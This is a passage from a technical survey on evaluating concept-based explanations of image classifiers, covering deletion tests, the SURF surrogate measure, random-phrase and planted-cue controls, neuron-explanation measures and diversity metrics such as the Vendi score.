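A higher ceiling accounts for most of the gain in LAD's insertion score when the number of concepts increases. The score rose from 0.941 with ten concepts to 0.992 with 100, while the ceiling rose from 0.950 to 0.995. Akash and colleagues present the higher score as an improvement in faithfulness.

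On retinal photographs, LAD, FACE, CRAFT and ICE all reached the insertion ceiling of 0.980, so only their deletion scores could distinguish them. LAD scored 0.954 and FACE 0.863. On photographs of skin lesions, LAD's deletion score was only 0.418, though still the highest of the three methods tested. Its concepts lay mainly on the lesion's edge and the surrounding skin, and Akash and colleagues think removing those concepts left the classifier with the evidence from the lesion's interior.

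A vision transformer scored 0.98 on insertion and 0.02 on deletion. This network classifies images from a separate summary vector, which the test left intact, so Akash and colleagues do not consider its deletion score comparable with the others. The insertion score probably has the same problem, because it equals the accuracy on the rebuilt activations, also 0.98. The formula would give that value if accuracy stayed the same at every step, including the one with no concepts inserted.

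### Whether the scores test the phrase

Swapping the names "pointy ears" and "green eyes" after LAD has learned its directions for "cat" would not change the insertion and deletion scores, because the directions, their strengths and the order of removal would stay the same. The scores therefore test the directions but not the phrases, which depend entirely on the CLIP maps that produced them.

Those maps may not separate the phrases well. If two columns of S are identical, the fit depends only on the sum of their directions, and the data don't determine how to divide that sum between the phrases. Real columns may be nearly identical, because every phrase describes the same class. Akash and colleagues observe that the CLIP scores for different phrases are fairly uniform before the fit and spread out afterwards. They see this as evidence that the classifier's features determine which concepts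 remain. The spread could also arise if the fit divided the activations among similar columns according to small accidental differences.

The counts in the table also raise doubts about the concept names. On average, LAD's first concept is almost enough to restore the right label out of 1,000, and deleting one or two concepts is enough to lose it. If the first concept for "cat" were "pointy ears", the network would recognise a cat from its ears alone and fail to recognise one without them. That might be true for some classes, but it seems unlikely to be typical of 500 classes. The first concept's direction may instead contain much of the class's average activation.

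A random-vocabulary control would help settle this. The evaluator would give LAD 25 phrases from unrelated classes, such as "fretted scale" and "brick exterior" for "cat", and repeat the whole procedure. If the deletion score stayed near 0.90, the high score would be due to fixing the maps, not to the meaning of the words. Shuffling the maps between photographs before the fit would test the same thing. Akash and colleagues report neither control in the paper or its supplement.

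The best evidence for the names comes from LAD's heat maps for new photographs, because LAD draws them without CLIP. "Maple neck" falls on the neck of the guitar in several photographs, whereas FACE's leading concept moves from one part to another. Akash and colleagues chose the examples by a rule fixed in advance, which reduces the risk of a flattering selection. However, they show only a few classes and don't measure how often the map matches the phrase. On the vision transformer, the map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head.

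LAD also prints a percentage beside each phrase, which readers may misunderstand. It is the concept's share of the rebuilt activations, calculated without the head, so a concept could have a large share and no effect on the class logit.

### The case against deletion

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion as a measure of faithfulness. Their first objection is that concepts can't be removed cleanly. Setting a region to grey or a concept's strength to zero should remove the whole concept and nothing else, but earlier research on pixel-level explanations found that the usual replacement values don't guarantee this. Covering a zebra's stripes with grey, for instance, also adds a grey patch with its own edges.

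Their second objection is that deletion takes the input outside the range of the network's training data. A network can behave unpredictably on such inputs, so accuracy may drop because the input is strange rather than because the concept is missing. In one earlier experiment, researchers deliberately altered a model's responses to unrealistic inputs so that an explanation method no longer revealed the model's dependence on undesirable features.

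Methods also differ in how they delete concepts. ACE, an early method that groups image segments into concepts, paints regions grey. Others fill regions with new content, or set either some of the network's weights or the concept strengths to zero. Kumar and Ahuja note that each method came with its own test, and that researchers had not compared these tests.

### SURF: computing the logits from the explanation

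Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), works at the network's final layer. For each class i, the explanation supplies directions and an importance α_ik for each one. SURF estimates the logit as a weighted sum:

ŷ_i = α_i1 P_i1(z) + α_i2 P_i2(z) + … + α_iK P_iK(z)

P_ik(z) is the strength of concept k in the features z, as the method defines it, and K is the number of concepts. SURF learns no extra parameters. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate should be this simple because a reader has to do the same calculation mentally to get from the concepts to the prediction. If the surrogate is a complicated network, the reader still doesn't know how the concepts lead to the prediction.

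SURF then reports two errors. The logit error is the average of |y_i − ŷ_i| over all images and classes. The probability error is half the sum of |p_i − p̂_i| over all classes, averaged over images, and runs from 0 to 1. An invented example with three classes shows why both use every class:

| | Zebra | Horse | Donkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's logits | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Surrogate's logits | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
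| Classifier's probabilities | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Surrogate's probabilities | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The surrogate predicts the right class, so it would score perfectly on top-class agreement, but its logit error is 1.33 and its probability error is 0.41.

### The randomisation check

Since there is no ground truth for faithfulness, Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on three explanations whose ranking they already knew. The first was perfect because it used the final layer's own weights. The second kept the directions but randomised the importances, and the third randomised both. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on Caltech-101, an image dataset with about a hundred object categories. The table gives the percentage of images on which the surrogate and the classifier chose the same class.

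| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's measure | 100 | 100 | 3.3 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure, cross-entropy loss | 9.02 | 9.02 | 97.6 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure, L1 loss | 6.13 | 6.13 | 6.1 |
| SURF | 100 | 97.5 | 1.3 |

ICE's measure rebuilds the features from the concepts and passes the rebuilt features through the original head. It never uses the importances, so an explanation that randomly ranked "mud" above "stripes" would score as well as one with the correct ranking.

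ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small network with about a million parameters to turn the concept strengths back into features. In one version, the random explanation scored far higher than the perfect one. The small network can evidently learn to predict the class by itself, so a high score is weak evidence that the explanation is good. With a different training loss, the measure gave about 6% in every case.

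SURF's two errors rose at each stage, and Kumar and Ahuja conclude that only SURF passes the check. SURF's design favored this result, because the surrogate has the same form as the final layer and its formula contains the importances. The check is a minimum requirement, and the measures from ICE and ConceptSHAP failed it.

The probability error also rose from 0 to 0.862 when only the importances were random, and to 0.883 when everything was, so it barely separates correct directions with random importances from a fully random explanation. One reason may be that the error depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose a classifier with 101 classes gives the right class a logit of 10 and all the others 0. If a surrogate divides every logit by ten, the order stays the same, but the probability of the right class falls from over 99% to under 3%. Importances such as TCAV scores and Sobol indices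 are not in units of logits, so how an evaluator rescales them could change the result considerably.

### Existing methods under SURF

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3 |
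| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6 |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2 |

The fully random explanation had a logit error of 3.17, so the first four methods did no better than chance on that measure. Even the sparse autoencoder misplaced about a fifth of the probability. MCD and HU-MCD, which represent each concept with several directions, did fairly well, but they include a remainder that nobody can interpret or show to a user.

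The choice of test can change which method looks more faithful. In earlier work, HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD on a deletion test. With SURF, this was also true when both methods used few concepts, but MCD became more faithful as the number of concepts grew.

The poor result is partly due to SURF using these methods for something they weren't designed to do. Most of them learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, but SURF also uses the concepts for "piano" to predict the piano logit of a photograph of a crocodile. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that this takes the concepts outside their normal range. Someone who wants to know why the classifier labels crocodiles as it does may not care about an error in the predicted piano logit, unless "piano" is close to being the classifier's top class.

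SURF also applies only to the final layer, where the relation between features and logits is already linear and fully known, so it doesn't explain how the network gets from pixels to features. It takes directions without names, so swapping the phrases "pointy ears" and "green eyes" would leave the score unchanged, as it would for insertion and deletion. The explanation with a perfect score is the list of class weights, which no reader could understand. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF alongside a separate test of interpretability.

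### What defenders of deletion can answer

The objection about unfamiliar inputs is weaker at the final layer. If the head is linear, removing concept k lowers the logit of class c by exactly u_k(w_c · v_k), however unusual the remaining features are. LAD and FACE delete concepts at this layer, and SURF applies only there. The objection still applies fully to deletion in pixels or at earlier layers, though realistic fills can reduce the problem.

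Even with a linear head, the evaluator must choose what value to give the removed concept. A strength of zero may not occur in any real photograph, so the evaluator can repeat the test with other values, such as the concept's average strength in images of other classes, and see whether the ranking holds.

Deletion can also reveal that a surrogate relies on the wrong concept, even if it matches the classifier on every test photograph. Suppose stripes and tall grass always appear together in these photographs, with equal strength s, and the classifier's head computes the zebra logit as 5s from the stripes alone. A surrogate that computes 5s from the grass would have no error on them. Setting the strength of the grass to zero would leave the classifier's logit unchanged, but the surrogate's would fall to zero.

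Kumar and Ahuja excluded deletion from their randomisation check, so they have not shown that deletion would fail it. An evaluator can easily run a similar check by removing the same directions in random order and comparing the scores. LAD's 0.902 would be good evidence for its ranking if a random order gave 0.40, but not if it gave 0.88.

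## Random words and classifiers with a known answer as controls

To interpret a faithfulness score, an evaluator needs to know what the same test gives for a phrase that is certainly wrong and for one that is certainly right. Random words serve as the wrong phrases. Right phrases are harder to obtain because no one knows for certain which cues an ordinary classifier uses, so researchers build classifiers that depend on a chosen cue and check whether the test finds it.

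### Random words instead of descriptions

Two papers from 2023 showed how well random words can do. One studied CLIP as a classifier. CLIP compares a photograph with a text prompt for each class and picks the class whose prompt is most similar. An earlier method, DCLIP, had improved accuracy by adding GPT-3's descriptions to the class name, as in "waffle, which has a round shape", and averaging the similarity over each class's descriptions. Some of these descriptions were unlikely to help, such as "webbed feet" for Peking duck, which is a dish in this dataset. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the descriptions with 30 random strings per class, such as "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m", and called the result WaffleCLIP. They also tried several ways of scrambling the real descriptions. The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets for one version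 of CLIP.

| Text added to the class name | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34 |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 |
| One random set of GPT-3 descriptions, the same for every class | 58.16 |
| The class's descriptions with their words shuffled | 57.55 |
| Another class's descriptions | 55.03 |

Random text gave the same improvement as the descriptions with one version of CLIP, and was 0.2 and 0.6 points behind them with two others. Roth and colleagues think most of the improvement comes from averaging over many prompts, which gives a more reliable text vector for the class name. When they used only the best-matching description instead of the average, accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below CLIP with no descriptions.

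In the last row, the wrong descriptions did worse than none, so the meaning of the descriptions still has some effect. The size of this effect varied widely. Swapping the descriptions between classes lowered accuracy from 43.29% to 33.63% on satellite images, but accuracy stayed at about 52.5% on photographs of 200 bird species. An evaluator who used only random words as a control would miss this difference. Swapped descriptions are a better control because they are fluent and visual but belong to the wrong class.

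Roth and colleagues also found that GPT-3's descriptions changed more of CLIP's predictions than random text did, even on datasets where random text was more accurate. They conclude that the two have different effects and work well together, citing an increase in accuracy from 58.57% to 60.21% when they combined them. However, the combined version also added a broad category such as "food" to the prompts. Random text with the category but without the descriptions reached 59.47%, so the descriptions added only about 0.7 points.

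### Classifying without the class name

In those experiments the class name was always in the prompt, so CLIP never had to recognise anything from nonsense alone. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, left the name out. They computed the CLIP similarity between a photograph and each of K phrases, then trained a linear classifier on those K numbers. The phrases were either GPT-3's descriptions or nonsense made of one to five random English words. Accuracy on four of their eight datasets, in per cent, was:

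| Dataset | Nonsense, K = 4 | GPT-3, K = 4 | Nonsense, K = 512 | GPT-3, K = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 2.42 | 12.98 | 64.79 | 67.64 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten broad classes) | 31.26 | 60.30 | 92.81 | 93.67 |
| Car models | 5.06 | 13.41 | 75.09 | 75.13 |
| ImageNet animals | 3.78 | 8.81 | 75.12 | 75.75 |

With four phrases, GPT-3's descriptions did clearly better than nonsense phrases. With the longest lists, the gap was under three points on all eight datasets, and the nonsense phrases did slightly better on photographs of food. Yan and colleagues also tried phrases made of random colours and the word "wings". These did better than the nonsense phrases in short lists but worse in long ones, probably because they all measure much the same thing.

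Yan and colleagues chose GPT-3's phrases with a search guided by the class labels, which may partly explain the phrases' advantage in short lists. Eight phrases selected by this search classified 31.67% of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 7.02% for eight GPT-3 phrases drawn at random. The nonsense phrases were apparently drawn at random, so a fairer control would run the same search over an equally large pool of nonsense.

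### Why a long list can succeed without meaning anything

Meaningless phrases can reproduce a classifier's scores exactly. Suppose an image has only two features, z₁ and z₂, and the class score is z₁. Let "foot loud" have the direction (1, 1) and "jmhj" the direction (1, −1). Their scores for an image are z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, so an explanation that gives each phrase a weight of one half produces z₁, the correct class score, for every image.

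The same is true for any number of features d. If the phrases' directions include d linearly independent ones, every linear function of the features equals some weighted sum of the phrase scores. Yan and colleagues conjecture that the CLIP vectors of random phrases are nearly perpendicular, so that about as many phrases as features (512 in the version of CLIP they used) preserve all the information.

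Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out what happens with shorter lists. They drew K directions at random from a normal distribution and approximated a linear classifier w · z + b by the best weighted sum of the K scores. They proved that the expected squared error is at most

λ_max (1 − K/d) ‖w‖² if K < d, and 0 if K ≥ d

Here λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features, 128 random concepts reduce this limit by a quarter and 384 reduce it by three quarters. The actual error may be lower, and phrases from a text encoder may not behave like random draws from a normal distribution.

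The argument also applies to a surrogate for an existing classifier. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so 2,048 linearly independent nonsense directions with fitted weights could reproduce all its logits exactly. A surrogate's close agreement with the classifier is evidence for the phrases only if an equally long list of nonsense, fitted in the same way, does clearly worse.

### Limiting the number of effective concepts

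Srivastava and colleagues address this problem by comparing concept bottleneck models only at the same *number of effective concepts* (NEC), which is the number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class, averaged over the classes. If three classes use three, five and seven concepts, the NEC is five. A penalty during training sets most of the weights to zero, which keeps the NEC low even when thousands of concepts are available.

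They also built a model, VLG-CBM, with more careful concept labels. A language model proposes phrases for each class, and Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text queries, looks for each phrase in the training photographs. The system drops any phrase that the detector never finds with enough confidence. This should remove phrases such as "loud music", which an earlier bottleneck model had used. With an NEC of five, VLG-CBM was between 4.27 and 51.09 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods on five benchmarks. Averaged over several NEC limits, its lead was between 0.45 and 29.78 points. It makes sense that the lead is smaller when models may use more concepts, because poor concepts are harder to notice in a long list.

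The limit doesn't guarantee that the remaining concepts match their names. Training can still pick the five most useful directions from a very large pool, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a meaningless direction that fits a class by chance. A random-phrase control therefore needs a pool of the same size.

VLG-CBM's labels can also be wrong because the detector searches each photograph only for phrases proposed for that photograph's class. If "striped fur" is on the list for zebras but not for tigers, every tiger is labelled as having no striped fur. A concept trained on such labels may partly learn to recognise zebras, and limiting the number of concepts would not reveal this.

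Of the 2026 work discussed earlier, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* uses as many random controls as concepts, and FaithTrace draws its controls from the predicted class's bank.

### Corrupting the labels to test the measure

Random phrases can also expose a bad measure. Kumar and Ahuja's randomisation check did this for surrogates by scrambling the explanation. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, instead scrambled the record of which images contain the concept, and they tested 18 measures in this way. Each measure compares two lists of numbers for the same images: the activation of a unit, such as a neuron, and a label that is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. Starting from the correct concept, they corrupted the labels in two ways:

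- The *missing labels test* changes about half of the 1s to 0s at random, which imitates a phrase that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats.
- The *extra labels test* changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, which imitates a phrase that is too general, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds to dogs.

A good measure should give a lower score after either change. An invented example shows why many don't. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for ten of 1,000 photographs and 0 for the rest, and the correct phrase applies to exactly those ten. *Recall* is the share of activating photographs that have the concept. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of photographs with both the activation and the concept, divided by the number with at least one. The other two columns are the CoSy measures, AUC and mean activation difference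 (MAD). Ties count as half in the AUC, and the MAD is left undivided.

| Labels | Recall | AUC | MAD | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (10 photographs) | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Half missing (5) | 0.50 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| Doubled (20) | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

Removing half the labels barely changes the AUC or the MAD, because the five photographs that lost their label are far outnumbered by the 990 inactive ones. Oikarinen and colleagues identify this imbalance as the main reason measures fail. Most measures work reasonably well when a concept is common, but neurons often respond to only a small fraction of images.

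They then tested real neurons in vision and language models. The next table shows how often the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001.

| Measure | Half the labels missing (%) | Labels doubled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| MAD | 59.8 | 99.3 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |

To pass, a measure had to detect the change in more than 90% of cases, both for real neurons and for simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly. Only correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. Correlation failed when half of the sample consisted of the images with the highest activations, which is a common way to reduce the number of images that need labels. Oversampling these images makes correlation behave more like recall, which cannot detect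 phrases that are too general.

Both CoSy scores favour phrases that are too specific, and Oikarinen and colleagues argue that any test based only on generated images has this problem. If an evaluator generates pictures of "zebra-skin rugs" for a neuron that responds to all stripes, the pictures will activate the neuron, but the evaluator won't see that striped shirts would too. A high score shows that the phrase is enough to activate the neuron, but not that it describes everything the neuron responds to. To check that, the evaluator also needs ordinary photographs with concept labels and a measure that passes both tests.

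Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on neurons whose correct concept was known, such as output neurons. They scored every neuron-phrase pair and checked whether correct pairs scored higher than incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation averaged 0.88, CoSy's version of AUC averaged 0.76, and MAD averaged 0.70.

Even a high correlation doesn't show that the concept affects the class decision, so the evaluator still needs the editing tests described earlier.

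### Classifiers with a planted cue

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 classifiers with known dependences to test an automated investigator called SAIA. Each classifier combines two existing models. Grounding DINO looks for an object, such as a bird, and a second model checks for an attribute, such as a beach background. The combined score follows three rules:

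1. If the detector finds no bird, the score is a low random number.
2. If it finds a bird on a beach, the score is the detector's own.
3. If it finds a bird somewhere else, the score is the detector's own reduced by a share α.

For example, a detector score of 0.80 for a bird in a forest becomes 0.08 when α is 0.9 and 0.40 when α is 0.5. The attributes include colour, material, setting, background, and the age or gender of a person with the object. Some dependences are deliberately unusual. For example, one apron detector gives higher scores to aprons worn by men.

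SAIA uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write and run experiments. It can look up the real photographs with the highest scores, generate or edit images, and read the classifier's scores, but it cannot see the network's internal values. After it reaches a conclusion, another copy of the language model writes 20 prompts for images of the object. Ten include the suspected attribute and should score high, while the other ten leave it out and should score low. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA revises its hypothesis and tries again, for up to ten rounds. Most runs stopped after two to four rounds.

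Li and colleagues scored SAIA's final hypotheses in two ways. One, the *predictiveness score*, uses ten images predicted to get a high response from the classifier and ten predicted to get a low one, and is the share of these predictions that are correct. This score rose over the rounds and ended above those of three methods that don't revise their conclusions. It is not fully independent evidence, because SAIA uses nearly the same test to decide when to stop. Li and colleagues also scored the true description of each dependence, which shows how much of any shortfall comes from the image generator and the scoring.

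For the other measure, GPT-4 compared two hypotheses with the true description and chose the one closer in meaning. With α at 0.9, it chose SAIA's hypothesis over those of the other methods in 59% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. This is a modest advantage, and the chosen hypothesis could still be wrong. Since the true attribute was known, the share of hypotheses that named it would have been more informative.

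Li and colleagues did count correct answers in a smaller experiment with two planted attributes. Five classifiers required both attributes, such as a bench being wooden and on a beach, and SAIA found both in four of them. For five others, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one. An earlier agent without the revision step never found both. Li and colleagues think SAIA probably stops searching once it has found one attribute that works. Removal tests also have trouble when either attribute is enough.

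SAIA also did worse on the unusual dependences than on the familiar ones, though revision helped with both. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's priors limit the hypotheses it generates. Without planted cues, this fault would be hard to detect, because a plausible wrong answer about an ordinary classifier looks much like a correct one.

All 130 classifiers have a planted dependence, and SAIA is instructed to look for one, so the benchmark can't show how often SAIA would report a dependence that isn't there. Adding classifiers without a planted cue would measure this, much as DEXTER's test included a network trained on balanced data.

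### A known bias as a weaker test

Taparia and colleagues tested RLPO on a case with a partly known answer. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate blond from non-blond people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, because earlier research had found gender bias in this task. They added prompts about gender to RLPO's seeds, and "female face" got a higher TCAV score than "male face" for the class "blonde". They take this as evidence that RLPO can reveal a model's biases.

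The result agrees with the expected bias, but it would be stronger evidence if RLPO had found gender without a prompt for it. "Female face" could also score higher because of hair colour, if Stable Diffusion draws women with blond hair more often than men. To separate the two explanations, the evaluator could generate women and men with the same range of hair colours. The evaluator could also test a second classifier, trained on data in which blond hair is equally common in both sexes. The difference in scores should then shrink or disappear.

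### What planted cues leave open

If a method misses a cue that reduces the score by 90%, it will probably miss weaker ones too, so failure on a planted cue is informative. Success is harder to generalise, because Li and colleagues' cues are strong and most of the classifiers have only one. Every cue also has a name, because the builders specified most of them to the second model as a text phrase. An ordinary zebra classifier may combine hundreds of weak cues. Some of these may have no short name, and others may almost always appear together, such as grass and a low horizon.

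Whether a control suits a method also depends on how the cue gets into the classifier. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the attribute check is a yes-or-no switch outside the object detector. A very small change to the features normally won't flip the switch, so TCAV and FaithTrace could miss the cue even if they work well on ordinary networks. Testing these methods requires a network that learns the cue during training, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment with captions printed on photographs. The evaluator then has to confirm that it did, for example by removing the cue and measuring the loss of accuracy.

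### A minimal control protocol

These results suggest a short list of controls for anyone testing generated phrases:

1. Choose the measure, the layer and the number of phrases before looking at any results.
2. Run the whole procedure on nonsense phrases, with the same size of pool, the same search and the same number of phrases in the final list.
3. Repeat it with phrases from another class. If these score as well as the right ones, the test may be responding to fluent visual language in general.
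4. If the measure uses concept labels, remove half of the positive ones and then double them. Don't rely on the measure alone if either change leaves the score almost the same.
5. Train one copy of the classifier with a planted cue and one without. Use at least one cue that a language model would not expect, and count both missed cues and false alarms.
6. Report each phrase's score next to the full range of control scores.

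The number of random controls limits how strong a claim the evaluator can make. A phrase with no more effect than a random control still has a 1 in 20 chance of outscoring 19 of them, so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 controls. For 25 phrases, the Bonferroni correction lowers the level to 0.2%, which requires at least 499 controls.

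## Measuring diversity and redundancy

Twenty-five phrases can all beat their controls and still repeat each other so much that a reader learns only four or five things from them. Several formulas measure this repetition, but researchers use "diversity" for three different comparisons, and a high value isn't desirable in all of them.

### Three comparisons with one name

When pictures stand for a concept, as in TCAV and RLPO, diversity can mean variation among the pictures. The pictures for "stripes" should all show stripes but differ in everything else. Otherwise, the learned direction will also include whatever else they share, such as grass.

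Diversity can also mean how much the concepts in a list differ from each other. Diversity in this sense should usually be high, but if a classifier responds to three kinds of stripe, a faithful list will contain three similar phrases.

Finally, diversity can mean variation between the explanations of different images or classes, which should reflect how much the inputs differ. A zebra and a goldfish need different explanations, while two nearly identical zebra photographs with the same label should get nearly the same one. A system that returns "natural lighting" for every picture varies too little, and one that returns "striped coat" for one frame of a video and "dry grass" for the next probably varies too much.

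### The formulas

Let t₁ to t_n be the vectors of n phrases or images, each scaled to length one. The common measures are:

- *Mean pairwise cosine similarity* is the sum of t_i · t_j over all pairs, divided by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. Lower means more diverse.
- *Unique share* is the number of phrases left after de-duplication, divided by the number generated. De-duplication may remove only exact repeats, or also phrases whose CLIP similarity to another exceeds a threshold.
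- *Number of meaning clusters* is how many groups of related phrases a list touches. The evaluator forms the groups beforehand by clustering the text vectors of a large vocabulary.
- *Self-BLEU* measures shared wording between sentences. BLEU-4 for one sentence is b(p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4), where p_k is the share of its k-word sequences that also occur in the reference sentences and b is a penalty for short sentences. Self-BLEU treats all the other sentences as references and averages the result, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Lower means more diverse. It doesn't suit two-word concepts, which contain no four-word sequences.
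- *LPIPS* measures the distance between two images. It runs both through a network, scales the activations at each position to length one, and computes the sum over layers of the average of ‖w ⊙ (a − a′)‖² over positions. Here a and a′ are the two images' activations, w is a set of weights fitted to human judgments of similarity, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Averaged over pairs, higher means more diverse. Because it compares matching positions, it also responds to changes of layout.

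The *Vendi score* gives the effective number of distinct items. The evaluator puts all the similarities in a table K, with ones on the diagonal, and finds the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_n of K/n. The score is

exp(−λ₁ ln λ₁ − λ₂ ln λ₂ − … − λ_n ln λ_n)

It equals 1 if all the items are identical and n if every similarity is zero.

In an invented example, "striped coat" and "black and white bands" have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to "muddy ground". The mean pairwise similarity is 0.37. If K is the similarity matrix, the eigenvalues of K/3 are about 0.641, 0.326 and 0.033, which gives a Vendi score of 2.15. Without "black and white bands" the score would be 1.99, so that phrase adds only 0.16 to the effective number of concepts.

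The mean similarity alone can't distinguish a list with one near-duplicate from a list with moderate overlap throughout. Three phrases that all have a similarity of 0.37 to each other have the same mean as the list with one near-duplicate, but their Vendi score is 2.65. It helps to report the highest pairwise similarity too.

### Variation among the images of one concept

Taparia and colleagues ran RLPO three times for the zebra class and compared the CLIP vectors of images from the same seed prompt. The average cosine similarity was 0.99 for each of "stripes", "running" and "mud". This is good evidence that the search is repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the images within a set differ. A system that drew the same striped pattern every time would also score about 0.99. Their test of what they call diverse representations measures novelty, since it measures how far the images lie from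 the class's photographs.

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, measure the variation more directly. Their method generates example images for the channels of a frozen classifier without using any photographs. During training, it draws two images for each sampled channel, averages the classifier's features over all positions to get vectors v₁ and v₂, and penalises their cosine similarity:

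diversity loss = average over channels of (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

The penalty is meant to keep the generator from producing the same picture repeatedly for a channel. Using the classifier's own features makes sense because two pictures can differ in CLIP's space and still have nearly the same classifier features. The penalty partly conflicts with the main goal, since both images must activate the same channel and so must have something in common.

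An evaluator can avoid this conflict by removing the concept before measuring. If z is an image's feature vector and v is the concept direction, scaled to length one, then z − (z · v)v is what remains after the concept is removed. A high mean similarity among these remainders means that the images share something other than the concept. Real photographs of the same concept provide a reference value. Astolfi and colleagues found that synthetic images were more alike than real ones in CLIP's space, which suggests that generated sets will often look too uniform.

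### Differences between the concepts in a set

The average CLIP similarity between RLPO's zebra concepts was 0.67 for stripes and running, 0.69 for running and mud, and 0.73 for mud and stripes. These values are clearly below 0.99, so the three seeds led to different images. Whether the values are low is less clear, because CLIP similarity between unrelated images is often well above zero. Comparing images from two unrelated seeds, such as "chandelier" and "trumpet", would provide the missing baseline.

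Taparia and colleagues also used Hotelling's T-squared, which compares the gap between two groups' averages with the spread inside the groups. It was between about 7,600 and 13,100 for different concepts and below 3 for repeat runs, so they concluded that the concepts come from different distributions. The statistic grows with the number of images, though, so even a small difference can become significant. Images for similar concepts, such as "striped coat" and "black and white bands", could easily be classed as two distributions.

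Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, followed the share of distinct phrases while they trained a vision-language model to describe unlabelled photographs. The model writes 16 descriptions of each photograph, and CLIP scores them by

R = log [exp(t · v_x / τ) / sum of exp(t · v_x′ / τ) over all images x′ in the batch]

where t is the description's vector, v_x is the photograph's vector and τ is a constant. A description scores well if it fits its own photograph better than the others. The model then trains on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring descriptions, and the cycle repeats for ten rounds. Over these rounds, both the number and the share of distinct phrases rose and then levelled off, whether the researchers removed only exact repeats or also phrases that CLIP rated as similar.

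Some increase was to be expected because the score rewards descriptions that don't fit other photographs. Using CLIP for both training and de-duplication also makes the result less independent. A simple classifier trained on the image-phrase similarities reached 83.5% accuracy, compared with 69.2% using phrases from before training, which is better evidence that the new phrases were useful. But this doesn't show that the phrases explain an existing classifier.

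*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli et al., 2026) measures diversity by counting how many clusters of meaning a class's concepts come from. Its method, GRACE, writes the vector that a model such as CLIP gives an image as a weighted mix of text concepts. The vocabulary is full of synonyms, and dozens of them would appear at once if a small network, the calibration module, did not reduce the weight of concepts that are irrelevant to the image. The researchers grouped the vocabulary into 120 clusters by its text vectors. One cluster contained "kitchen", "kitchen design", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry". The 25 strongest concepts for a class came from a median of 16 clusters with the calibration module and 9 without it.

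The improvement from 9 to 16 is large, but other systems should not aim to exceed 16. If the clusters were equally large, 25 phrases drawn at random would fall into about 23 of them. Random phrases are, as expected, more diverse than GRACE's, because the real causes of a classification tend to be related. The random figure is an approximate ceiling, and a list that comes close to it deserves some suspicion.

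### Explanations of similar images

Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026), in *WeNLEX*, tested how much generated explanations vary across images. Their system writes one sentence for each diagnosis that a chest X-ray classifier predicts. For each X-ray in the test, they retrieved the ten most similar ones with a separate medical image model, generated a sentence for each, and compared the sentences' meanings with Sentence-BERT, which turns sentences into vectors. They call the result a cosine distance but read lower values as more diverse, so it behaves like a similarity score. They also computed Self-BLEU over all the sentences for the same diagnosis.

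The table shows both measures for several versions of the system. The last column shows how often CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, could recover the classifier's prediction from the sentence alone.

| Version | Self-BLEU | Similarity across ten similar X-rays | Prediction recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system trained on a written explanation for every case | 8.79 | 0.73 | 90.0 |
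| Adversarial training to imitate clinicians' sentences | 41.58 | 0.81 | 71.8 |
| Direct matching to the distribution of clinicians' sentences | 10.36 | 0.65 | 86.9 |
| Matching, plus reconstruction of the image's features | 2.67 | 0.53 | 77.8 |
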